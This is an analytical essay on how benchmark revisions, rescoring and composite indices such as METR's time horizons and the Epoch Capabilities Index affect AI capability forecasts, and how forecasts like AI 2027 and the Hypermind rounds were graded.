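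A chart that put Opus 5's 30.2% next to Astra's 99.9% would make the new model seem to have gained 70 points. To find out how much of that came from the harness, someone would have to run Opus 5 on the second harness too. The gap might be smaller for a model whose developer hadn't designed those features. Until someone does that run, only scores from the standard harness can continue the series.

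ARC Prize had also rescored the benchmark's launch results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% in the March 2026 version of ARC Prize's paper, but Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% in the April version. Opus 4.6 can't have scored more than 0.37% in March, so its score rose by at least a third. The change barely matters for a forecast about reaching 50%, but it would change the outcome of a bet on which company led at launch.

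The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one number, so changing any of them can move every model's score. Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 53 on version 4.3. If the next leading model scored 58 on version 4.3, it would beat Astra by 5 points, but a chart that used Astra's old score would show a decline of 3 points.

A forecaster can't work out how to convert other models' scores from Astra's old and new scores alone. Subtracting 8 points turns 61 into 53, but so does multiplying by 0.87. For a model that scored 30 on the old version, the first method gives 22 and the second gives 26. Neither method would work if the new tests favour some developers' models, much as the style-control setting changes which model leads the Arena.

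### Keeping a series usable

Rerunning older models helps most, because it shows how much of a change comes from the revision. The operator should choose models that cover a wide range of ability. If METR's table had included only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the revision would have seemed to raise every model's horizon by about 10%, and readers would not have seen that GPT-4's horizon fell by up to 57%.

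Rerunning older models takes time. METR needs about 1,000 runs per model, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Developers also withdraw older models. METR ran one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but METR had to use its own old software. An operator planning a revision should therefore start with the models closest to retirement, even if the new version of the benchmark isn't quite ready.

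It also helps to publish scores on both versions for a common period, so that new models get a score on each. METR keeps its first two versions on its page, but version 1.0 stops at November 2025. A forecasting question from 2025 that depends on the original tasks has no official figure for any model added after that. Continuing the old version for another year would have covered many such questions and provided more models with scores on both versions. But version 1.0 had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, so its estimates for the newest models would have been very imprecise.

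Dated copies protect against changes made without a new version number. They also matter for combined indices such as Epoch's, whose older values can shift when Epoch refits the index. The most useful copy includes the result of every attempt on every task and the code that turned those results into a score. METR publishes data and code for its first two versions, and outsiders have used the data to test other methods.

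*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. So the trend seems fairly robust to how METR handles the human times, while replacing tasks changed it by more than twice as much. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

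In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether human time is a good measure of how hard a task is for AI. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Whichever version of the benchmark a forecaster uses, a straight trend in time horizons doesn't necessarily mean that AI ability is improving at a constant rate.

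### Correcting errors or keeping the series

Leaving a clear mistake in a benchmark to keep the series continuous is worse than breaking the series. It may not preserve the trend either, because the mistake's effect can change as models improve. METR's curve-fitting mistake inflated strong models' horizons and tended to lower weak models' horizons, so it made progress look faster. If horizons really grew 40-fold in two years and the mistake made the latest one 25% too high, the data would show 50-fold growth and a doubling time of 129 days instead of 137.

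Faulty FrontierMath problems would have had the opposite effect, because a lowered ceiling makes steady progress look like a slowdown.

The objection is weaker when an operator adds new tasks to a benchmark that still works. METR had good reasons to add longer tasks, but it acknowledges choosing them without rigid selection criteria, so the trend could change because of which tasks happened to be available. An operator can reduce this risk by writing down the intended mix of topics and lengths before seeing how models perform on the new tasks.

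An operator can also correct an error without deleting the old figures. It can make the corrected version the main one and keep calculating the old score for as long as open questions depend on it. This takes almost no extra work if only the calculation has changed, as with METR's March fix. If the tasks have changed, the operator has to pay for two sets of runs, and it may reasonably refuse to keep running a test it knows is broken.

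## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A trend based on one benchmark breaks when the operator revises the benchmark and ends when the best models saturate it. Stitching reduces these risks by fitting many benchmarks at once to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Forecasters can then add new benchmarks as old ones saturate, and compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both.

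The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new scores come in. It uses the same basic equation as Ho and colleagues' forecast to 2028.

### How stitching works

The method resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and works out both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

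score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

As before, C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope is steeper when the tasks vary less in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Suppose three tests, Easy, Middle and Hard, all have a slope of 1. One model scores 73% on Easy and 27% on Middle, so Middle is 2 units harder than Easy. A stronger model scores 73% on Middle and 27% on Hard, so Hard is 2 units harder than Middle. If Easy has a difficulty of 0, the weaker model has a capability of 1 and Hard has a difficulty of 4. The weaker model never took Hard, but the equation predicts that it would score about 5%.

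Real scores don't agree this neatly. Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. From these they estimated 253 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, minus two values fixed by convention. The fit takes a few seconds on a computer. It starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values.

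Some scores came from Epoch's own runs, which used a consistent harness, and others came from outside sources whose harnesses varied. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to connect benchmarks to each other. They also left out the many agents built specially for SWE-bench Verified, because those agents would have looked more capable than they were.

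### Fixing the scale

A model's predicted score on a benchmark depends only on α(C − D), where α is the benchmark's slope, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so very different sets of values can fit the data equally well. For example, a model with capability 2.65 on a benchmark with difficulty 2.3 and slope 3 has a logit of 3 × (2.65 − 2.3) = 1.05, which gives a predicted score of 74%. Adding 10 to both the capability and the difficulty leaves the logit and the score unchanged.

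Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, as the fixed reference point for their scale, and found that using a different benchmark made little difference to their results.

The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Only differences in capability are meaningful, so a capability of 2 isn't twice a capability of 1. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, with o1-mini about halfway between them at 2.16.

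### A worked forecast

Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 3, and the best model, GPT-5, should score about 74%. A score of 90% corresponds to a logit of 2.20, which requires a capability 0.73 above the difficulty, or 3.03. The best model's capability therefore has to rise by 0.38 units, which takes about eight months at 0.55 units a year.

The 95% interval for the growth rate, 0.45 to 0.67, gives a range of seven to ten months. This range leaves out the uncertainty about the benchmark. If the slope is 2 instead of 3 and today's best score is still 74%, reaching 90% would take more than a year.

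A forecaster who already has a reliable score for the best model doesn't need the benchmark's difficulty. The current score gives the starting point, and the slope determines how fast scores rise from there. But the slope is hard to estimate on a new benchmark where few models have scored well.

### The 2024 acceleration

The average of 0.55 units a year combines a slower period and a faster one. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data, the best-fitting break between them was in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the doubling that the researchers had required to call a change an acceleration. At the later rate, the invented benchmark would reach 90% in under seven months.

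They also tested what a forecaster would have predicted at the start of September 2024, and report that a straight-line forecast would have been slightly too low. They picked the date to make the test hard, because OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

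"Slightly" seems to understate the error in some reasonable forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 in June 2024. Someone who started there and used the slower rate would have expected about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. That shortfall equals nine or ten months of progress at the average rate.

To test how well the method detects an acceleration, Ho and colleagues generated artificial scores for models whose true capabilities they knew. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if the doubling applied to all the models. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions.

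Suppose a real acceleration happens in 10 of every 100 periods and the method detects all of them. It will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so only 23% of its alarms will correspond to real accelerations. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right. A forecasting question about whether AI progress has sped up shouldn't resolve on this method alone.

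METR's time horizons are further evidence for the 2024 acceleration. They may have gone from doubling every seven months to every four, which is 1.75 times as fast. This evidence isn't fully independent, since reasoning models could have been unusually good at the kinds of task that both measures contain.

### Capability and time horizons

Because their combined measure predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, Ho and colleagues also used it to translate capability into a time horizon. The formula is

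time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

For GPT-5, this gives a time horizon of about 3 hours, between METR's original estimate and the revised one from January 2026. An error of 0.1 in capability changes the estimated horizon by 45%.

The paper converts growth of 0.55 units a year into a horizon doubling time of around five months in its main text and about four in a footnote. The footnote's figure follows from the formula, because exp(3.69 × 0.55) is 7.6 and a quantity that grows 7.6-fold a year doubles every 4.1 months. A doubling time of five months would require growth of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the interval. Over three years, horizons would grow about 440-fold at the footnote's rate and about 150-fold at the main text's.

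The paper's own forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, even if progress continues in a straight line.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index sets its scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, instead of fixing one benchmark. Those models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 points on the index, and 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year.

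The set of benchmarks has grown from 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview* to 59 in its later *Included benchmarks*, which gives scores for 264 models. The fitting method has also changed since the paper. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight.

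Slope matters to a forecaster too. In the same source, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI-1. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI-1. A shallow slope is therefore worth looking for in a benchmark that has to last, though it also makes similar models harder to tell apart.

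The rate of 14 points a year comes from Epoch AI's analysis of reasoning models released since September 2024, using data from 1 September 2026. Other models had gained 6 points a year. Epoch's earlier analysis split the models by date instead and found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The two analyses give similar rates for recent progress but different rates for earlier progress, partly because the earlier analysis used data back to 2021, and Epoch considers the data from before 2023 very uncertain.

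Extending the September 2026 trend gives 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. This interval is for the next model that sets a record, not for the highest score at the end of the year. Between records, the highest score stays the same while the trend line keeps rising. On 13 August 2026, the trend line was at 164.5, but the highest score was still 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 set on its release in June. Unless a new record arrives just before the end of the year, the highest score then will probably be a little below the line.

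The margins of error are also wide compared with the gaps between leading models. Claude Fable 5 had a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and three other models scored within 1.5 points of it. The outcome of a bet on which of them would top the index would depend heavily on which new scores Epoch happened to add.

The paper's time-horizon check would no longer be a fair test of the index, because METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 inputs, which guarantees some agreement between the two.

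### One number for many skills

Ho and colleagues accept the objection that no single number can describe a model that is better at coding than at reading images, and say they chose one number for simplicity. Its predictions fit their data fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern, common among Claude models, of strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

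In response, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the first two keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, but re-estimate a model's capability using only its scores in that field. The cybersecurity index needed 34 extra benchmarks because the general index had almost none on cybersecurity.

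The correction can be large. Suppose a model scores 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index, and a mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2. The model's predicted score on that benchmark is 50% using the general index and 73% using the mathematics index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude scored above its general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics, although the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

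These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They are useful for comparing models within a field, but the benchmarks themselves are still better for a long-run forecast about that field.

### Weights and inherited faults

The weighting of benchmarks is partly arbitrary. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters them separately, its questions count twice as much relative to the others. For a model with scores on four equally weighted benchmarks, splitting one would raise that benchmark's share of the total from a quarter to two fifths without adding any information about the model.

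Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest fitting individual questions, which would make the grouping irrelevant, but many benchmarks publish only an average. Epoch avoids the clearest case by using only the newer FrontierMath score if a model has taken both versions. It still lists FrontierMath's Tier 4 separately from the easier tiers, and ARC-AGI-1 separately from ARC-AGI-2. Listing them separately is defensible because the harder tests distinguish between stronger models, but it probably gives those families of tests extra weight.

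A new benchmark's difficulty is probably overestimated until some models do well on it. If the true difficulty is 3.5 and the estimate is 4, a forecaster will expect the best model to reach 50% about 11 months later than it actually does. The error should shrink as stronger models take the test. Ho and colleagues show wide margins of error for such new benchmarks.

Stitching also carries over any faults in the individual benchmarks. If 8% of the answers in the invented benchmark's key are wrong, no model can score above 92%. A model would then need to solve 98% of the remaining questions to score 90% overall, and the best model would take 20 months to reach that score instead of eight.

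Epoch now corrects for this where it can by rescaling scores so that guessing gives 0 and the highest achievable score becomes 1. For the original FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. If a 43% error rate means a ceiling of 57%, a published score of 45% becomes 79%. If only half of the errors made models lose the point, the ceiling would be 78.5% and the same score would become 57%. The two corrected scores are a full logit apart, so the choice of ceiling could noticeably change the estimated capability of models with few other scores.

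Developers can also train for particular benchmarks or publish only their best results. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by estimating capabilities separately on benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and on benchmarks that none had. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits often produced similar gaps, so the difference was not statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison used just 19 benchmarks and a developer may report a score without having trained for the benchmark.

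Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting, but it can't prevent developers from training for a benchmark. Epoch mentions some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

The overall trend is more robust than any single model's score. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted their statistical model 100 times, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64. But dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as heavy use of mathematics and reasoning problems or a lack of realistic work.

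### When the tests themselves change

As benchmarks saturate, the set of informative tests keeps changing. Krakauer argues that this complicates comparisons over time. He calls the changing set a "moving battery", after the psychologist's term for a group of tests given together.

Stitching deals with part of this by using models tested on both old and new benchmarks to link the two. But it assumes that the old and new benchmarks measure the same general ability. If the informative benchmarks mostly tested knowledge in 2023 and long software tasks in 2026, a 14-point rise would reflect a different kind of progress in each year.

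Krakauer's data offer some evidence that the shared ability has become less dominant. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. On five benchmarks, that combination accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers starting to specialise.

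Seven models is a small sample, and saturation could have produced the same result. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so some of the variation in the later period may have been noise near the ceiling. Krakauer also tested the data for a second general ability and could not confirm one. The first combination was statistically significant in both periods.

A single scale therefore still seems reasonable for these benchmarks, though less so than in 2023. A forecaster can check whether a change in the tests affected the recent trend by recalculating it with only the benchmarks that were informative throughout the period. If the result differs from the published trend, some of the apparent change in the speed of progress probably comes from the choice of tests.

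### Old scores that move

An index that adds benchmarks and models has a practical drawback for forecasters. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its index fits all the data together, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. The table compares earlier Epoch AI figures with those of September 2026.

| Model | Earlier score | September 2026 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 | Pinned |
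| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.55 | 154.98 | −0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.31 | 155.93 | −0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 | 162.48 | +1.48 |

The changes are well within the margins of error, but they are large enough that they could affect how a forecast resolves. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach "Fable-level", defined as an index score of at least 160, by March 2027. The leading Chinese model in the September table, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3. A revision as large as Claude Fable 5's would close more than half of the 2.7-point gap without a new model.

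The threshold of 160 has also become a looser test of matching Claude Fable 5. It was 1 point below the model's score in the earlier table and 2.5 points below it in September. A question about matching that model would be better if it asked for a score within 1 point of Claude Fable 5's in the same edition of the index.

Asking for the difference between two named models' scores protects a forecasting question from shifts in the whole scale, but not from separate changes in the models' scores. Claude Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.6 grew from 5.5 points to 7.5 between the two tables, a bigger change than in either model's own score.

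Epoch also says it may revisit the two pinned models. If it stretched the scale, every difference would change too. A question can allow for this by using a ratio, such as a model's lead over GPT-5 divided by GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Fable 5 in September, the ratio was 12.5/20, or 0.62.

The other approach is to fix the edition, for example by using the table that Epoch shows on a given date. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has changed the method or the benchmarks. The person resolving the question may adjust the scores if their meaning changes. This safeguard is sensible, but forecasters can't know what the adjustment would be, and each possible answer covers only 5 points, so a small adjustment could change the result.

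For a bigger bet, it would be better to fix the scale when the question opens. The rules could keep every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the edition in use at that time and estimate only the new model's capability, much as Epoch does for mathematics and software. New data about other models then wouldn't affect the result. This works only while new models are still tested on enough of the old benchmarks and those benchmarks aren't saturated, so it suits a one-year question much better than a five-year one.

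### Re-estimation and chain-linking

Price indices face a similar problem, because the things people buy change over time. Statisticians often solve it by chain-linking. They measure how much the price of one year's basket of goods rises by the next year, then switch to an updated basket and measure its rise over the following year. If the first basket rises by 5%, an index that started at 100 goes to 105. Switching baskets leaves the index at 105, and a 4% rise in the second basket then takes it to 109.2.

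An AI index could also use chain-linking, but it would add gains in points instead of multiplying percentages. Suppose the best model scores 155 when Epoch adds several new benchmarks, and the new fit puts that model at 154 and a newly released one at 159. Re-estimation would revise the old score to 154 and publish 159 for the new model. Chain-linking would leave the old score at 155, add the gain of 5 points, and publish 160. A question about reaching 160 would resolve No under re-estimation and Yes under chain-linking.

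Chain-linking suits forecasting questions because it leaves published scores unchanged, but this also makes old mistakes permanent. If Epoch discovered that a benchmark had leaked, re-estimation could correct every score that depended on it, while a chained index would carry the error forward. Errors also accumulate across links, so nine links with independent errors of 1 point each have a combined error of about 3 points, or more if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

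Neither method solves the problem of changing tests. Each link in a chain compares older and newer models on tests that suit both, so the gain from one year to the next is fairly easy to interpret. The total gain over ten years is harder to interpret because no single set of tests covers the whole period.

Re-estimation is better for studying long-run progress because it uses everything known about each model, but a chained series would be more convenient for settling bets. Epoch could publish both from the same data, as long as each new edition includes enough models from the previous one to measure the link between them.

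## Scoring and updating forecasts after a switch

When a forecaster switches benchmarks, the forecast can change because of new evidence about what models can do, a new measure, or a new threshold that a model has to reach. Readers often take the whole change as news about AI. A forecaster who publishes only the old and new numbers leaves them to guess how much each factor contributed.

Models scored on both the old and new measures help to separate new evidence about capability from the effect of changing the measure. Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and wrote the following month that those about software engineering already felt much too conservative. In between, METR had switched to Time Horizon 1.1 and tested Claude Opus 4.6. The record time horizon rose by 1.3 doublings, from 289 minutes (Opus 4.5 on the old tasks) to 719 minutes (Opus 4.6 on the new ones). Judging by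 Opus 4.5, which went from 289 to 320 minutes when the tasks changed, the new tasks account for about a ninth of this rise. But GPT-5 gained 55% from the switch, and if Opus 4.6 gained as much, the new tasks account for almost half.

### The April 2026 update

It is harder to separate the causes in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which revises forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Both predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, about 18 months earlier. Four things had changed:

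- The data included three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 (new evidence).
- The time horizons came from METR's new suite (a new measure).
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from 3 years to 1 (a new threshold).
- He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of the new models and partly because of the new suite.

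Cutting the requirement from 3 years to 1 removes about 1.6 doublings (log2(3)). That is 6.3 months of progress if horizons double every 4 months and 8.7 months if they double every 5.5 months, so the cut could account for between a third and a half of the revision.

This is only a rough guide, because the AI Futures model doesn't assume a constant doubling time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model uses time horizons to set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder needs. The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows, which can change. The table shows what constant doubling would imply, starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

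| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 68 months | 49 months |
| 1 year | 59 months | 43 months |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and 43 months from then is September 2029. That is more than a year after Kokotajlo's new median, so he must expect doublings to get shorter or be relying partly on other evidence. If doublings get shorter, the ones between 1 year and 3 years would be among the quickest, and removing them probably saved less than 6 months. The saving also depends on the order of the changes, since in the table cutting the requirement saves 9 months if applied before the change in doubling time and 6 months if applied after it.

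Lifland's median moved about as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update doesn't mention any lowering of his threshold. He cut his doubling time by less, to 4.5 months, although a faster rate moves a more distant date more. A shift of this size therefore didn't require a lower threshold.

METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 5.4 months to 4.3 when it switched to the new task suite, a drop equal to most of the difference between Kokotajlo's old and new estimates. Much of the change in his estimates may therefore come from remeasuring older models, though someone who saw only the estimates might conclude that progress had sped up over the winter. Kokotajlo was still right to take the new trend seriously if the new tasks are better, as METR believes. But the 3-year requirement he chose with the old tasks in mind may not mean the same thing on the new ones.

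Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This could count the model twice, since its time horizon had already made the trend steeper. Lowering the requirement is reasonable if the model did more useful work than he had expected from one with an 80% horizon of about an hour, because a shorter horizon might then be enough to replace engineers. Readers can't easily check this judgement. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project describes Kokotajlo's view that an automated coder only needs to handle tasks up to a certain length, after which its horizon would grow faster than the length of the tasks it has to do. Whoever wrote the reply admits not fully understanding the argument.

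The group changed its measures again in August, adding revenue and uplift (how much AI speeds up work) to time horizons. Its timelines shortened only slightly. A small overall change can result from larger changes that cancel out, so a breakdown is useful even when the median hardly moves.

### A median of 14% and a score of 33%

Forecasts are harder to judge when a benchmark's problems keep changing. In late 2025 the LEAP panel predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a changing set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

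According to a reader's comment on the same page, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The standard error is 12 percentage points. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval from 12% to 62%, which just includes the forecast of 14%. A model that would solve 14% of such problems in the long run has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15.

Models get more than one chance on this question, and lower scores on later sets can't reduce the result, so it will resolve at 33% or more. If the model in the previous example took four independent sets, its chance of reaching 33% on at least one would be about 18%. A forecaster should therefore have predicted the best score on the most favourable set, which will usually be higher than that model's average across sets.

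The median answer of 14% was clearly too low, but the result is weaker evidence about how much experts underestimated programming ability. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one of the 15 problems. If GPT-5.2's true rate had also been one in 15, its chance of solving five or more would have been about 1 in 450. It was therefore almost certainly better than they were, but how much better is very uncertain.

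The reader who gave these figures argues that the improvement was smaller than it looks, because the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them and GPT-5.2 added only two. But this compares four models' attempts with one model's. It would be better to test the same models on problems from several quarters. Four sets of 15 problems would reduce the standard error for a score of 33% to about 6 percentage points, and comparing the same models' scores across sets would show whether some sets were easier.

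### When the benchmark stayed the same

Forecasters have made clearer mistakes on benchmarks that didn't change. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of what the best scores on four benchmarks would be each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that Steinhardt's group had created.

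In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) scored the first round of forecasts. Forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Forecasters had also expected MATH not to pass 50% until 2025, three years later than it did.

The questions were the same at the start and the end, so changes to the test can't explain these errors. Hypermind's software can explain a little of the error, because it limited how wide a range people could enter. Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the software had allowed a wider range. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

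Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt gives the previous record as 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, a forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. This is a good reason not to judge forecasters on one date, even if the benchmark is sound.

Steinhardt's own later forecasts did better. In Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better. So people could forecast these benchmarks reasonably well after seeing one large error.

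Even here, people disagreed about which results counted. A reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code, though only after the closing date. Another reply explained that the questions were about performance without a calculator, because a short program can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer. The creators had stated this restriction in a comment in early 2022, which a forecaster could easily have missed. Steinhardt also excluded a method that raised performance by about 10% but used training data the rules didn't allow.

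A 2022 tournament provides a second test on stable benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models did significantly better than participants expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Together with the Hypermind results, this is much stronger evidence than five solved problems on LiveCodeBench Pro that forecasters of that period underestimated progress.

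### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project had to grade its own forecasts after some of the measures had changed. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress up to superintelligence. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

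That figure depends on how the grader averages. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but 7 of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. The choice matters because the April update uses the pace as evidence for its timelines. If the scenario has AI surpassing human coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication, a pace of 0.65 delays this until March 2028, and a pace of 0.84 delays it until July 2027.

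One of the slowest results was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. If the faulty tasks that OpenAI later found capped scores at 83.6%, the prediction could not have come true. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that faults were holding scores down, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, though they may have memorized some of those solutions. Faulty tasks can't explain the whole miss, because the best score was still 9 points below the 83.6% cap.

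On METR's time horizons, the scenario was either on schedule or well behind, depending on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's statistical model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. Both comparisons are informative, because the group should get credit for what its model predicted, but readers in April 2025 saw the erroneous curve.

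The pace of 1.04 includes an adjustment for METR's new suite, and leaving out such an adjustment can change the result a lot. If a forecaster had predicted two doublings and the model had achieved exactly two on the old tasks, a 55% gain from new tasks would add 0.63 doublings, and the pace would appear to be 1.3 instead of 1.

The group also lowered its estimate of starting uplift after a METR trial, released after *AI 2027* came out, found that early-2025 coding tools made experienced programmers slower. But it still graded progress from the original baseline. For example, a forecast might predict that uplift will rise from 1.3 to 1.6, and later estimates might put it at 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. Uplift would then show no progress from the old baseline, but two thirds of the predicted gain from the new one.

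Someone involved in the grading explains in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the low grade mostly reflects this change of mind about the level of uplift, and that they weren't sure how best to handle it. It would have been better to publish grades against both the original and revised baselines, because the first tests whether the group understood the situation in April 2025 and the second tests whether it predicted the rate of change.

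Many of the benchmarks that the group considers most important in 2026 have no grade because they didn't exist when it wrote *AI 2027*.

### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest's 2025 survey scored several forecasts on benchmarks that had changed after people made their predictions. The median forecast for OSWorld was 60%, but a major update in July altered most of its tasks. The operator later changed another 10% of the instructions, and Epoch AI notes that a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. The final score of 72.6% is therefore hard to compare with the 24.5% that forecasters started from.

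OpenAI's score for o3 moved the median FrontierMath forecast from around 30% below the eventual result to around 10% above it. Part of that revision was a response to a better model and part to OpenAI's own testing, since the survey resolved on Epoch's scores.

The RE-Bench question had more specific rules. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a copy of the survey question, refers to the "original 7" tasks, but the published result of 1.13 covers only five of them. The best model's score on all seven would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. All three scores fall in different answer ranges on Manifold.

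These problems may have affected individual track records. AI Futures Project reports that Jonas Vollmer, who finished 10th of 413, had his worst result relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified. Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen had theirs on RE-Bench. All three had predicted faster progress. They may simply have been wrong, but SWE-bench Verified had a lowered ceiling and RE-Bench was missing two tasks, so both questions were poor tests of their forecasts.

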